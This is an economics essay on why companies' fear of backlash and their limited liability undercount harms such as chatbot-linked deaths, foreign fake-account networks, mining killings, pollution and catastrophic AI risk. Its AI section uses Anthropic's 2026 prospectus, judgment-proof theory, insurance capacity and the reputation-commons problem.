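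Courts have only begun to consider causation. A California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue a separate lawsuit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death may be a separate question from whether it caused the son's. He decided neither. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families who did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

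### The precedent of tobacco

Investigators have traced diffuse harm before. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients with and without lung cancer, and found far more heavy smokers among those with the disease. Later studies showed that long-term smokers were often more than ten times as likely to get lung cancer as people who had never smoked. By the formula above, smoking causes at least 90% of lung cancers among smokers with that level of risk, so a court has little reason to attribute such a smoker's cancer to chance.

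American states also avoided the question of which cigarette had harmed which patient by suing over the cost of treating smokers as a group. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206bn over 25 years, divided mainly by market share. So a diffuse harm caused by several companies can still become very expensive for them. But the settlement came 48 years after Doll and Hill's study, and at a discount rate of 7%, a dollar due in 48 years costs a company about four cents today.

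Litigation over social media has moved faster. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that a California judge had sent three claims of harm to young users' mental health to trial as test cases. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube came the following March. Eight states took a similar approach when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state may be able to win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. As with Volkswagen, the penalty could then be large but have little to do with how many people were hurt.

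The states' complaints also mention bad tax advice and damage to users' critical thinking. A wrong tax answer might cost somebody $50, and most people who lose $50 that way will not notice the mistake or sue over it. Damage to critical thinking is even harder to trace, because doctors have no diagnosis to record and the damage has no obvious start date.

For more serious harms, researchers would need to compare what happened to similar people who used a chatbot in different ways. OpenAI has the conversations but usually doesn't learn what later happened to the user, and the death records are held by health authorities, who can't see the conversations. Mandatory reporting could combine some of this information. Even then, a small increase in a common problem would be much harder to establish than the link between smoking and lung cancer.

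## Harm to people who cannot make a company pay

Even when everybody knows which company caused a harm, the company may lose nothing. Suppose the cart maker sells its oldest carts to a dealer, who hires them out in a refugee camp abroad. The brakes on one fail, and it runs over a child. Dozens of people see it happen, and the maker's name is on the side of the cart. But the child's family will never buy a cart, and they can't vote in the country whose government regulates the maker. They have no money for a lawyer, no reporter visits the camp, and no campaigner takes up their case.

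People have no voice if they cannot influence the company through purchases, votes, lawsuits, the press or allies. Their leverage is then zero, and so is the company's expected loss. This is probably rare, since a family in the camp will occasionally find a lawyer or a journalist, so the invented example of people without a voice used a leverage of 5%. The difference between 5% and zero hardly matters to a firm deciding whether to recall its old carts.

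### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, tried to explain which groups managers listen to. Salience is their word for the priority that managers give to a group's claims. It depends on whether managers believe the group has three attributes:

- **Power**: the group can get the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't, through force, money or influence over its standing.
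- **Legitimacy**: people generally accept the claim as proper.
- **Urgency**: the claim matters a great deal to the group and cannot wait.

A group with one attribute gets little attention, a group with two gets a moderate amount, and a group with all three comes first. The family in the camp has a legitimate and urgent claim but no power. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call such groups "dependent", because they need somebody else to use power on their behalf. Their example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in which local residents, seabirds and marine mammals relied on Alaska's government and the courts.

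The model therefore predicts that managers will give the family some attention, and much more if a powerful ally adopts their claim. The formula for backlash, by contrast, gives their claim no weight. Both can be right, because the formula covers only what the company stands to lose, while managers may also attend to a claim because it is just.

Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999) tested the model in *Who Matters to CEOs?*, a survey of the chief executives of 80 large American companies, and found that all three attributes were associated with higher priority. But they asked about shareholders, employees, customers, governments and communities, which all have at least some power over a large company, so the survey is weak evidence of how executives treat people who have no such power.

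### Facebook's fake accounts

Sophie Zhang's account of Facebook comes closer to testing this. According to Fortune (2021), she worked there as a data scientist for nearly three years, and on her last day in 2020 she posted a 7,800-word memo to the company's internal forum with evidence that governments in countries such as Azerbaijan and Honduras were using fake accounts to influence their own public. BuzzFeed News obtained the memo and reported on it first.

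The memo says Facebook used the risk of bad press to set priorities. The Week's *Former Facebook data scientist details how company 'ignored' manipulation* quotes BuzzFeed's account of the memo, which said Facebook tended to focus on activity that "posed public relations risks, as opposed to electoral or civic harm". Rappler reports that the priority regions were the United States and Western Europe, and that Zhang had to set aside cases in countries including Bolivia, Ecuador, Iraq and El Salvador. According to Gizmodo, this left mid-level employees like her to make decisions that could affect whole countries.

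The memo described a campaign in Honduras that used thousands of fake accounts and other assets to boost the president, Juan Orlando Hernández, according to The Siasat Daily's *Facebook ignored global political manipulations, ex-employee claims*. In evidence to the British Parliament, published as the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), Zhang said that Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half months to take the network down, and that the network returned immediately afterwards. She had personally briefed Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for integrity. She said everyone agreed that the situation was terrible, but not on how much priority it deserved.

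The model predicts roughly this for dependent groups, though the case suggests that power counts for more than the other two attributes. Nobody at Facebook seems to have thought that the Hondurans had a bad claim, but the Hondurans had no way to make Facebook hurry.

Shortly before the 2019 British general election, a false story about a hospital in Leeds spread on social media, and people publicly alleged that fake accounts were behind it. Facebook assigned Zhang to investigate, and she found no evidence of fake accounts. In Honduras, by contrast, she had the evidence herself and spent months trying to interest her superiors in it. Her job was to fight spam, and she did most of her work on political manipulation in her spare time.

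Two cases can't establish a rule, and there are more innocent explanations for Facebook's priorities. A company with too few investigators might reasonably start with the countries where it has the most users, although India, which had more Facebook users than any other country, was among those Gizmodo lists as low on Facebook's priorities or missing from them. Spain was also on Gizmodo's list despite being in a priority region, so a shortage of staff must explain part of the pattern. Zhang told the committee that the teams doing this work were chronically short of resources, and remarked that nobody hears the same about the advertising side.

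The committee's chair suggested that Facebook might have left the accounts alone because they drove up activity on the site. Zhang doubted it, since they were a minuscule fraction of the total. She guessed that the delay came from the time a takedown would need, and perhaps from reluctance to act against a president. She had found that fake accounts were often easier to remove if they had no direct tie to a politician. She explained that the people at Facebook who decided how to enforce the rules were also responsible for good relations with governments.

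If she is right, leverage can even be negative. Facebook expected little backlash from Hondurans if it did nothing, but it might have lost their government's goodwill if it acted. The law would not have helped them either. The British bill dealt with harm in Britain. Victims of a company can often turn to their own state, but Zhang thought it highly unlikely that Honduras or Azerbaijan would force Facebook to remove networks of fake accounts that their own governments were running.

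The Guardian published more of Zhang's evidence in April 2021. In response, Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021) described how, according to Zhang's memo, the country's ruling party had used thousands of fake assets to harass the opposition in 2019. Facebook had announced in October 2020, the month after the memo leaked, that it had removed a network linked to the party's youth wing. The timing may be a coincidence, but it fits Zhang's claim that press coverage prompted the company to act.

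According to Fortune, Facebook did not dispute the facts of Zhang's story but tried to play them down. A spokesperson told the press in 2020 that the company had built specialised teams to stop people abusing its systems. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict Zhang's complaint, because a specialised team still has to decide which country to look at first. Her evidence is limited in another way, since it shows how Facebook ranked cases but not how much damage the fake accounts did to anybody in Honduras.

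Zhang told the committee that Facebook cared about democracy partly because its employees "need to sleep at night", and partly because damage to democracy can lead to news articles that hurt its business. In Honduras, conscience led employees to agree that something was wrong, but the risk to the business was too small to make the company act promptly.

### Killings linked to mines

People with power over a company can sometimes use it on behalf of those who have none. The best evidence comes from *The Value of Names*, in which Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky collected data on 354 assassinations of people who had been active around mining, with 496 victims in 31 countries between 1998 and 2019. Most of the deaths in the news reports had no legal consequences for any mining company, and the researchers found no convictions or significant fines for the listed companies in their sample. The victims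 were not the companies' customers either, so if the trading-partner explanation were complete, investors should not have reacted.

The study counts a company as linked to a killing if a news or human rights report named it or its mine, so a linked company may have had no part in the crime. Shares barely moved on the day of the killing, but the average abnormal loss reached 2.0 percentage points after ten days. Compared with other mining companies in the same country, the fall was 2.0 to 2.8 points. The median company lost $100m to $150m, and the shares did not recover over the following months.

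Publicity seems to have caused the fall. Unnamed companies with mines nearby suffered no significant loss, so investors were not simply reacting to violence in the region. The researchers also measured how crowded the news was on the day of each killing by counting the minutes that the main American broadcasters gave to their top three stories. The named company's shares dropped when the killing fell on a quiet news day, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero on a busy one. After ten days, the gap between the two was 4.1 points. Other news doesn't change how serious a killing is or how risky the mine is as an investment, so the difference is hard to explain except by attention.

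Metal buyers are part of the mechanism. In the year after a killing, companies in countries with strong civil liberties signed fewer new contracts with the named mining company. The size of the drop is uncertain. The October 2025 version gives 32% in its abstract and 19% in its results section, while a summary by Kreitmeir and colleagues of the June 2026 manuscript, then still under review, gives 19–21%. Customers from countries with weak civil society did not cut back, and some may have bought more. Hedge funds also sold shares, but pension funds, which might be expected to care more about human rights, did not significantly change their holdings. The killings did not change the companies' social responsibility scores, so a fund that relied on those scores would not have learned of the killings from them.

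This is a large penalty for the companies named in reports. Each killing had an average of 1.4 victims, so even at $10m per life the harm is about $14m, and the median company lost at least seven times that. The $14m leaves out the effect on everyone else who wanted to protest against the mine. Kreitmeir and colleagues chose assassinations because they are severe, well documented and certain to be illegal, and regard the penalty for them as an upper bound for human rights scandals. A village that loses its water to the same mine would probably get less attention.

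Kreitmeir and colleagues suggest that the killings still continue because the people who benefit from them are not the people who lose money. A government that depends on mining royalties, or an armed group allied with it, may want an opponent silenced but doesn't own shares in the company. Consistent with this, companies that paid a larger share of a country's mining taxes were more likely to be linked to a killing. For a hypothetical company that paid all of them, the yearly probability would be 18 percentage points higher than for one that paid nothing, against an average of about 4%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that backlash has a limit, because even a bigger penalty for shareholders would not stop a crime that somebody else commits for his own reasons.

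### When the local newspaper closes

When a local newspaper closes, people with little power over a company lose a way to draw attention to the harm it does them. *Green dies in darkness* (Jiang and Kong, 2024) examined toxic emissions from American factories in counties where this had happened. It compared each plant with plants that the same firm owned in other counties, so a change in the firm's overall policy could not explain the result. Emissions rose by 10% in the counties that lost a newspaper, because the plants released more toxins per unit they made, not because they made more goods.

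Jiang and Kong found that differences in local economic conditions did not explain the increase, although a town that loses its newspaper may be in decline in other ways. Online media did not make up for the closures. The effect was stronger where there had been few newspapers per person to begin with, and in communities that cared more about the environment. The difference between communities suggests that newspapers need readers who care about the harm, because the readers provide the leverage in the formula once a newspaper has provided detection and attribution.

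Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, found a similar pattern in a wider range of misconduct. After a local newspaper closed, local facilities of listed companies committed 1.1% more violations, and their penalties rose by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the extra violations may have been serious. There is also some evidence that firms exaggerate their environmental record more after a closure, especially large firms with a good reputation (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *When the Press Falls Silent*).

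A 10% increase is substantial, since American plants release about four billion pounds of toxic chemicals a year. But it also implies that the newspaper had prevented only a small share of the pollution. If emissions rise from 100 to 110 when the newspaper closes, it had been preventing 10 units out of 110, or about 9%. The other 91% was released even while reporters were still there. Some of that pollution is legal and may be justified, but a local newspaper clearly does not make a company take into account all the harm it does to its neighbours.

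### People not yet born

Somebody who will be born in 2150 can't even look for a journalist, as the family in the refugee camp could in principle. Having no voice is a separate problem from delay, which matters because companies discount distant losses. Suppose a company that never discounts and never goes out of business is about to bury waste. The waste will leak in 200 years and do $100m of harm to the people living there, and everyone will know where the leak came from.

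The table uses invented figures to compare this company with an ordinary one that discounts at 7% but also survives. Future victims with leverage over a company can inflict a loss equal to 90% of the harm, and campaigners alive today can inflict a loss equal to 20%.

| Discount rate | Who can make the company pay | Expected loss today |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | The victims, in 200 years | About $120 |
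| 0% | The victims, in 200 years | $90m |
| 0% | Nobody | Nothing |
| 0% or 7% | Campaigners, now | $20m |

Perfect patience raises the loss from $120 to $90 million only if people alive at the time can and will make the company pay for the harm. If the victims are poor farmers who buy nothing from the company and have no court to go to, an immortal company has no more to lose than an ordinary one.

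People who cannot make a company pay might not try even if they could, because they may not recognize the harm. A person who grows up beside a dead river may never think of it as an injury, just as the shipyard workers took their breathlessness for granted. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem among researchers in his field in 1995 as a "shifting baseline". Each generation takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, and so overlooks earlier losses.

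Campaigners today can bypass both problems, as the last row of the table shows, because the company pays now. But the people who could act for future generations have a conflict of interest. When a company buries its waste badly, today's customers get cheaper goods, shareholders get the profit, and voters keep the jobs. Many of them care about their descendants, but they would have to give something up to act on that concern, and their descendants won't be around to complain if they don't.

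Animals are an even clearer case, because they will never be able to sue. They depend entirely on human sympathy, which people extend unevenly. After a 2013 documentary about SeaWorld's captive killer whales, attendance at its parks fell, and in 2016 the company agreed to stop breeding the whales, of which it had about 30. Campaigners have also persuaded many food companies to promise to use eggs from uncaged hens, so sympathy can extend to farm animals. But farmers still slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, with little protest from the people who eat them.

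### Whom the allies choose

A defender of reputation could answer that almost everyone has someone to speak for them, whether a journalist, a campaigner or an employee. The mining and newspaper studies support this. The defender could add that these allies need not take up every case. If the median mining company loses at least seven times the cost of a killing when reports name it, a one in seven chance of being named would be enough for its expected loss to match the harm.

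Allies don't choose victims at random, which weakens this argument. For example, *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined media coverage of about 5,000 natural disasters. A food shortage must kill tens of thousands of people to have the same chance of coverage on American television as a volcano that kills one person.

*Press and leaks* (Campa, 2018) found that local newspapers, too, were more likely to write about a plant's emissions if the plant was close to their head office. Plants near several newspapers' head offices also reported lower emissions to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, though part of the difference could come from what companies choose to report. Either way, a family living beside a remote plant gets less help from the press than a family in a city, however much pollution it breathes.

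Campaigners have limited money and must pick cases they can win. The victims in the mining study were mostly community leaders, activists, clergy and teachers, people whom others knew and would miss. The case of a miner's widow with no organisation supporting her is harder to publicise. Campaign groups also have good reason to choose a famous brand over an obscure supplier that does more damage, because the brand has customers who can stop buying from it.

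Employees can help with harms that no outsider has noticed, but only those they encounter in their work. Zhang could see fake accounts in Honduras because her job was to look for fake accounts. She still had to choose between countries, and the cases she had set aside were part of what she meant when she wrote that she had blood on her hands. The company also decides whether such an employee stays. Facebook dismissed Zhang, citing her performance, and she could no longer press for action on her unfinished cases.

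The company can predict these habits as well as anyone. It knows whether a plant has a newspaper nearby, and whether a country's troubles make the news in New York. If one in seven harms attracts an ally but the company can tell in advance which one, it has reason to prevent that one and ignore the other six.

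## Why the proxy stops counting at catastrophic AI harm

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, and acknowledged that people share this concern even "within our organization". Anthropic described the risks of people using AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure, and of AI systems causing large-scale harm without anyone telling them to.

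According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages. In them, Anthropic treats dangers to the public as dangers to the business. For example, Anthropic warns that if its models develop too fast for its safety measures, this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a similar warning that failing to manage safety risks could hurt Anthropic's brand, finances and results. The end of humanity therefore appears, like the pedestrian in the cart maker's risk register, as an event that could cost the company money.

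Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic left out the harm its products could do to people other than investors. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills. Chakravorti runs his own public register of AI risks, so he has an interest in pointing out such gaps, but one would expect these gaps in a document written for investors.

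The wording is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives because, as with annual reports, securities law requires a company to disclose risks to investors, whatever the company cares about.

Most harms that don't provoke a backlash are hard to notice, hard to trace or borne by people with no leverage. A catastrophe that killed a million people might be hard to trace, for instance if somebody used an AI model to design a virus, but everybody would notice it and the survivors would be furious. The proxy would still fail, because the harm would far exceed anything a company could lose.

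### The capped loss

Somebody who buys an Anthropic share for $83 can lose $83. The law limits shareholders' liability to what they have invested, so neither a court nor an angry customer can make them pay more. Together, the owners can lose at most the value of the company, and this limit is the capped loss. It leads to a simple argument:

1. A company weighs harm to the public by how much the company expects to lose.
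2. It cannot lose more than its owners have at stake.
3. A catastrophe could do many times that much harm.
4. The company therefore spends too little on preventing one.

Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, puts the company's value at $1.5tn on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The Tech Portal puts the value of existing shares at about $1.1tn.

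Comparing the capped loss with a number of deaths requires a price for a life. American government agencies use the value per statistical life, which reflects what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7m for 2024. This is equivalent to 100,000 people each paying $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, which together would prevent one expected death. At that price, harm reaches $1.5tn at about 110,000 deaths, and further deaths cost the owners nothing. The table assumes the company loses the full cost of the harm until its value runs out.

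| Deaths | Cost to the public | Owners' loss | Share registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $137bn | $137bn | 100% |
| 110,000 | $1.5tn | $1.5tn | 100% |
| 1 million | $13.7tn | $1.5tn | 11% |
| 10 million | $137tn | $1.5tn | 1.1% |
| 8 billion | About $110,000tn | $1.5tn | 0.001% |

The last row applies the method beyond its limits, since nobody can infer the price of human extinction from what people pay for safer cars. But even at a much lower price per life, the harm to the public would still exceed what the company could lose.

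Smaller companies reach the cap much sooner. If the cart maker is worth $500m, its loss stops growing at about 36 deaths. An AI start-up worth $1bn reaches the cap at about 73 deaths. On this reasoning, Anthropic's higher value makes it safer than a small rival with an equally dangerous model, because its owners have more to lose.

The figure of 110,000 deaths is also theoretical. A government might close an AI company after a disaster that killed 1,000 people. The owners would then lose $1.5tn, more than 100 times the $13.7bn value of the harm. So the fear of ruin could be a very strong reason to prevent disasters of any size, including the worst. But it gives the owners no reason to stop a disaster from getting worse once it is bad enough to ruin them. They gain from a safeguard that stops people from using a model to create a virus, but not from an emergency plan that would keep the deaths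 to 200,000 instead of 20 million. Polinsky and Shavell's polluter likewise has no reason to keep a release small, because the penalty for a large one is the same.

The victims could collect far less than the owners lose, because the value of the shares would disappear along with the business. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Divided among the families of 110,000 people, that is about $1.2m each. Suppliers could also claim part of it, since Anthropic had committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases.

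### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects safety. A firm that has to pay for the whole harm minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, just as society would want. If the firm's assets, W, are less than h, it minimizes x + p(x)W instead. Each dollar of care then saves the firm less than it saves the public, so the firm spends too little on care.

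Suppose an AI company worth $1.5tn starts with a 1% chance of causing $100tn of harm, and each $1bn spent on safety halves that chance. (These figures are invented.) The owners can lose no more than the $1.5tn the company is worth. The third billion lowers the chance from 0.25% to 0.125%, which reduces their expected loss by almost $1.9bn. The fourth would reduce it by only $0.94bn, so they stop at $3bn, leaving a risk of 1 in 800. For the public, spending is worthwhile up to the ninth billion, which would lower the risk to about 1 in 51,000. Stopping $6bn short of that leaves the risk 64 times as high.

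Strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes, gives these incentives. Shavell found that the negligence rule can work better. Under that rule, a company that takes the care the court requires owes nothing, so it may comply even if its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. But if its assets are far smaller, it will still take too little care. In the example, meeting the standard costs the company $9bn. If it spends $3bn instead and accepts a 1 in 800 chance of losing everything, its expected cost is about $4.9bn. Compliance would be cheaper only if the company were worth more than $25tn.

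Shavell also showed that judgment-proof firms do too much of a risky activity because they don't pay its full cost. An AI company may take reasonable care with each model but still release too many.

In Shavell's model, a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Backlash is limited in the same way, because customers can't withdraw more business than the company has. The limit also applies to legal remedies for weak backlash. A court can multiply a fine to make up for a low chance of detection, but it still can't collect more than the company owns.

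### A 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 trillion

Suppose an AI company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100tn of harm, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $100bn, so society should pay up to $100bn to remove the risk, or more if people would pay extra to avoid a disaster on that scale. The owners would lose $1.5tn if the harm occurred, so their expected loss is $1.5bn. That is the most they would pay to remove the risk, and it is 1.5% of the expected harm.

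People disagree widely about the probability of catastrophic AI harm. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), one Anthropic employee put the odds of extinction above 10%. Other experts consider such figures baseless, and nobody can check them against past cases. The table shows how much the probability matters for a $100tn harm.

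| Chance of the catastrophe | Most that society should pay to remove it | Most that the owners would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $100m | $1.5m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100bn | $1.5bn |
| 1 in 10 | $10tn | $150bn |

The owners' expected loss is 1.5% of society's in every row, so the dispute over probabilities doesn't change that ratio, but it does affect whether the gap matters. If the chance is one in a million, society needs only $100m of safety work, and a company of Anthropic's size might spend that for other reasons, such as making its product more reliable. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 but a $1bn fix would remove it, the owners would buy the fix out of self-interest. The conclusion that the company spends too little holds only if some useful precaution costs more than the owners' expected loss but less than the public's, which for a 1 in 1,000 risk means between $1.5bn and $100bn.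 Slowing the development of new models could easily cost that much, while another round of tests might not.

Very high estimates of the risk partly undermine the argument. An owner who believed there was a 10% chance of losing everything would pay up to $150bn to remove it, more than all of Anthropic's cash. But Amodei's estimate covers AI from every company, and Anthropic can directly reduce only the risk from its own models.

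### Extinction

If a company caused human extinction, no journalists, customers or regulators would be left to react. A manager who scored the event only by the backlash would have to give it a zero.

If AI killed everyone, investors would also have nobody to sell to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds and remarked that if the company killed everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". An investor who fears extinction therefore gains nothing by choosing one over the other, or by choosing a supermarket chain over Anthropic. People who expected the world to end might save less and spend more, but that would affect every company's share price. Alphabet lost about $100bn in market value in a day over a mistake about a telescope, yet a real increase in the chance of extinction need not lower an AI company's share price relative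 to other companies'.

Backlash before a catastrophe can still deter a company from risking human extinction. Voters who fear what might happen can demand laws, employees can resign, and a smaller accident can frighten the public. But this pressure depends on how afraid people are, and their fear may not match the actual danger.

### Founders who care about more than the company's losses

The argument assumes that a company weighs harm only by its own losses, which is doubtful at Anthropic. In a letter to investors quoted by Boston 25 News, the founders wrote that they started the company largely to help the world gain from AI and "avoid its dangers".

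Managers' moral reason to prevent harm keeps growing with the size of the harm, even after their financial reason stops growing. If they count harm to strangers at only 5% of its cost, a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100tn of harm adds $5bn to what they would spend on prevention, more than three times the owners' own expected loss of $1.5bn. Doubling the possible harm would raise the $5bn to $10bn but leave the financial reason at $1.5bn, so prevention depends more on managers' consciences as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

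Anthropic's founders also have the power to act on their concern. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

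This protects directors who want to spend money on safety better than it compels directors who don't. People the company has harmed cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. In Delaware, only shareholders can, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. Delaware also requires the company to report on how it has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than the results. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

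Anthropic's founders have less financial reason for caution than it might seem. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), each planned to sell about $260m of shares in the offering and keep a stake worth more than $18bn. If that stake became worthless, a founder would lose a fortune but still be very rich from the sale.

Managers' own survival is a stronger motive, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. If the company valued the lives of its roughly 5,300 employees at $13.7m each, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them all would be an expected cost of about $73m, far less than the $100bn that society should pay. But this comparison understates the motive, because managers can use shareholders' money to protect themselves. A founder might willingly spend $10bn of the company's cash to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.

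Managers can value their own lives highly and still take a risk the public would refuse. They may expect AI to cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them, or to make them richer and more famous than anyone else alive. They may also believe that a rival will build the same technology anyway, so stopping would deprive them of the rewards without making them any safer. A catastrophe can also kill millions of people in another country without endangering anyone at the company's head office.

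### Insurance

An insurer could raise the limit on what is at stake by adding its own money. If the insurer can see how careful a company is and charges less for better safeguards, the company saves money by making its models safer. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant has no financial reason to count the benefit to the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does, because it also pays for fire damage to their houses.

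Insurers have far too little money to cover catastrophic AI harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover it. The broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at a little over $700bn in 2025. That is about half of Anthropic's value and less than 1% of $100tn. An insurer's loss is also capped, so even an insurer that covered every AI company would have no financial reason to care about harm beyond what it could pay.

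AI companies also have little reason to buy that much cover. Shavell showed in 1986 that a judgment-proof firm, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, has less incentive to insure, since part of each premium covers harm the firm would never have had to pay for. Anthropic's owners can lose at most $1.5tn, so a policy that paid the next $10tn to victims would cost them money without protecting them from any loss. They would buy it only if the law required it.

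Insurers have been withdrawing coverage for AI risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), The Information reported in April 2026 that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. These are ordinary policies for all kinds of businesses, and specialist insurers may step in. But an exclusion gives an AI company less feedback on its safety than a high premium, which can fall when the company becomes more careful.

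### One company's accident, every company's reputation

An accident at one company can also hurt its rivals. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault.

When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they judge the whole industry by its worst accident. The companies then share a reputation, which King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) call a reputation commons in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*. As with a shared pasture, each company can damage it at the others' expense. They can agree on joint rules to protect it, or each can hope the others will do the work.

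Suppose there are five AI companies, each worth $1.5tn, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident. An accident would destroy the company responsible and halve the value of the other four, a total loss of $4.5tn. Each company could remove its own risk for $2bn. (Again, the figures are invented.)

A company acting alone refuses to take the precaution, because it would spend $2bn to avoid an expected loss of $1.5bn. Its precaution would also reduce its four rivals' expected losses by a total of $3bn. If all five companies took it, each would spend $2bn to avoid expected losses of $4.5bn, so they have reason to write a joint rule. Each also has reason to break the rule, because a company that secretly skips the precaution saves $2bn, adds only $1.5bn to its own expected loss, and still benefits from its rivals' precautions.

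After the Bhopal disaster, the chemical industry tried joint rules in a programme called Responsible Care. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, but by less once the programme had begun. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found no evidence that members improved their environmental performance faster than other companies. At the time, the programme had no explicit penalties for members that did nothing. Together, these results suggest that joint rules can protect an industry's reputation without making its plants much cleaner.

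American nuclear companies had more success. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and shows its ratings to the companies' chief executives. A company with poor ratings therefore has to face its peers, who know that an accident at one of its plants could close theirs too. A powerful federal regulator also backed the institute, so the institute's record doesn't show that an industry can police itself without one.

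It is unclear how far AI companies share a reputation. Anthropic presents itself to business customers as the safer choice, which would make little sense if customers couldn't tell the companies apart. After a minor accident at one company, some of its customers would probably move to a rival, which would gain from the accident. But new laws passed after a catastrophe would probably apply to every AI company.

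Even a perfectly enforced agreement would leave most of the harm out of the companies' calculations. In the example, it raises the loss they take into account from $1.5tn to $4.5tn. If an accident destroyed all five companies, the loss would be $7.5tn, still only 7.5% of a $100tn harm.

### The cost of slowing down alone

A company that expects a catastrophe to wipe out its value will give up at most a fraction p of that value to eliminate a probability p of that catastrophe. For a 1 in 1,000 risk, the limit is 0.1% of the company's value. For Anthropic, that is again $1.5bn, or about eight days of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

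Slowing down could easily cost more than that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, and NDTV Profit reports its warning that rivals may not adopt similar safeguards. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI develop better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

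Mowshowitz also gives a rough idea of what falling behind might cost. He thinks Anthropic's models were relatively weak in the third quarter and that its growth suffered. When the disappointing revenue figures came out, prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value. At the offering price, that would be $60bn, or 40 times what the owners would pay to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk. The figure is only suggestive, because one quarter's revenue depends on more than model quality, and investors had already allowed for some of the bad news.

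A company that slows down alone may also achieve less. If its customers move to a rival that takes more risks, the total danger falls by less than the company's own reduction, and could even rise. This reasoning may be correct even though it is convenient for a company that profits from carrying on.

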